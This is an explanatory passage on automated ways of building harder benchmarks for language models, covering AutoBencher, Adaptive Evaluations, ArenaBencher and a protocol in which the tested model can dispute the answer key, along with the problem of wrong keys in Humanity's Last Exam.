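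AutoBencher, a system from 2024, uses a language model to propose topics, write questions about them and shift towards topics where the tested models do badly. The language model works from material that the tested models don't have, such as a Wikipedia article, so it can write correct answers even to questions it couldn't answer without the source. Its questions caused 22% more errors than existing benchmarks. People still have to decide what the system should look for and which sources to trust.

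Adaptive Evaluations (2025) works more like a human attacker. One model analyzes a target model's answers on an existing dataset and writes new questions aimed at the target's weak points. The new questions passed human checks, and models other than the target also answered many of them incorrectly.

ArenaBencher, also from 2025, rewrites the questions in an existing benchmark. A language model checks that each new answer is correct and that the question still tests the same skill, and the system then gives priority to questions that several models get wrong. Using several models makes the selection less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't protect against wrong answer keys. If all the models' answers differ from the key, the question may be hard or the key may be wrong, and the checking model won't detect a wrong key if it makes the same mistake as the question writer.

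Marro and colleagues let the tested model dispute the answer key. Their protocol is meant for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions or check complete answers. It relies on specific mistakes often being easy to confirm, even in a long solution. For example, a person who couldn't verify a 50-page proof might still be able to check that a particular step doesn't follow from the one before.

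1. One model, the author, writes a question and its own answer.
2. A second model, the answerer, can object that the question is badly posed or that the author's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. Otherwise, the answerer gives its own answer. The author must either accept it or identify a specific error, for example with a counterexample.
4. Other models judge any dispute. If they aren't unanimous, people decide, looking only at the disputed claim and the arguments about it.

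An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown a specific error in it. Marro and colleagues then estimate the models' abilities from the results with a formula much like the one from item response theory:

$$\Pr(\text{answerer } b \text{ succeeds}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_b - \alpha_a - r_{a,i})}}$$

Here $\beta_b$ is the answerer's skill, $\alpha_a$ is the author's ability to write questions that other models fail, and $r_{a,i}$ is how much harder question $i$ is than that author's average. Nobody has to rate a question's difficulty in advance.

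In a test of the protocol on mathematics with eight models, the rankings were stable when the questions were resampled, and they agreed well with the models' results on human-written benchmarks. The rankings also changed little when weaker models replaced people in making the final decisions. That is encouraging for a future in which judges know less than the models they judge, although a stable ranking doesn't show that the individual verdicts were right.

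Letting the answerer contest the key addresses the problem of wrong keys, which the audits found in Humanity's Last Exam. If the answerer spots a wrong key, the question is removed instead of counting as a model's failure. But if both models make the same mistake, the author accepts a wrong answer and nobody objects. This could happen often, because models share many wrong answers. The protocol also drops questions that the author can't answer correctly, so it can't include problems beyond the ability of every model taking part. A human expert can supply such a problem, for example from unpublished research.

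Proof-checking software can remove some of this uncertainty in mathematics, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. In other subjects, there is often no short, decisive evidence of an error. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where independent experts could reproduce an answer. They left doubtful questions in the humanities and engineering in the "uncertain" set, with a note on the kind of specialist needed to settle each one.
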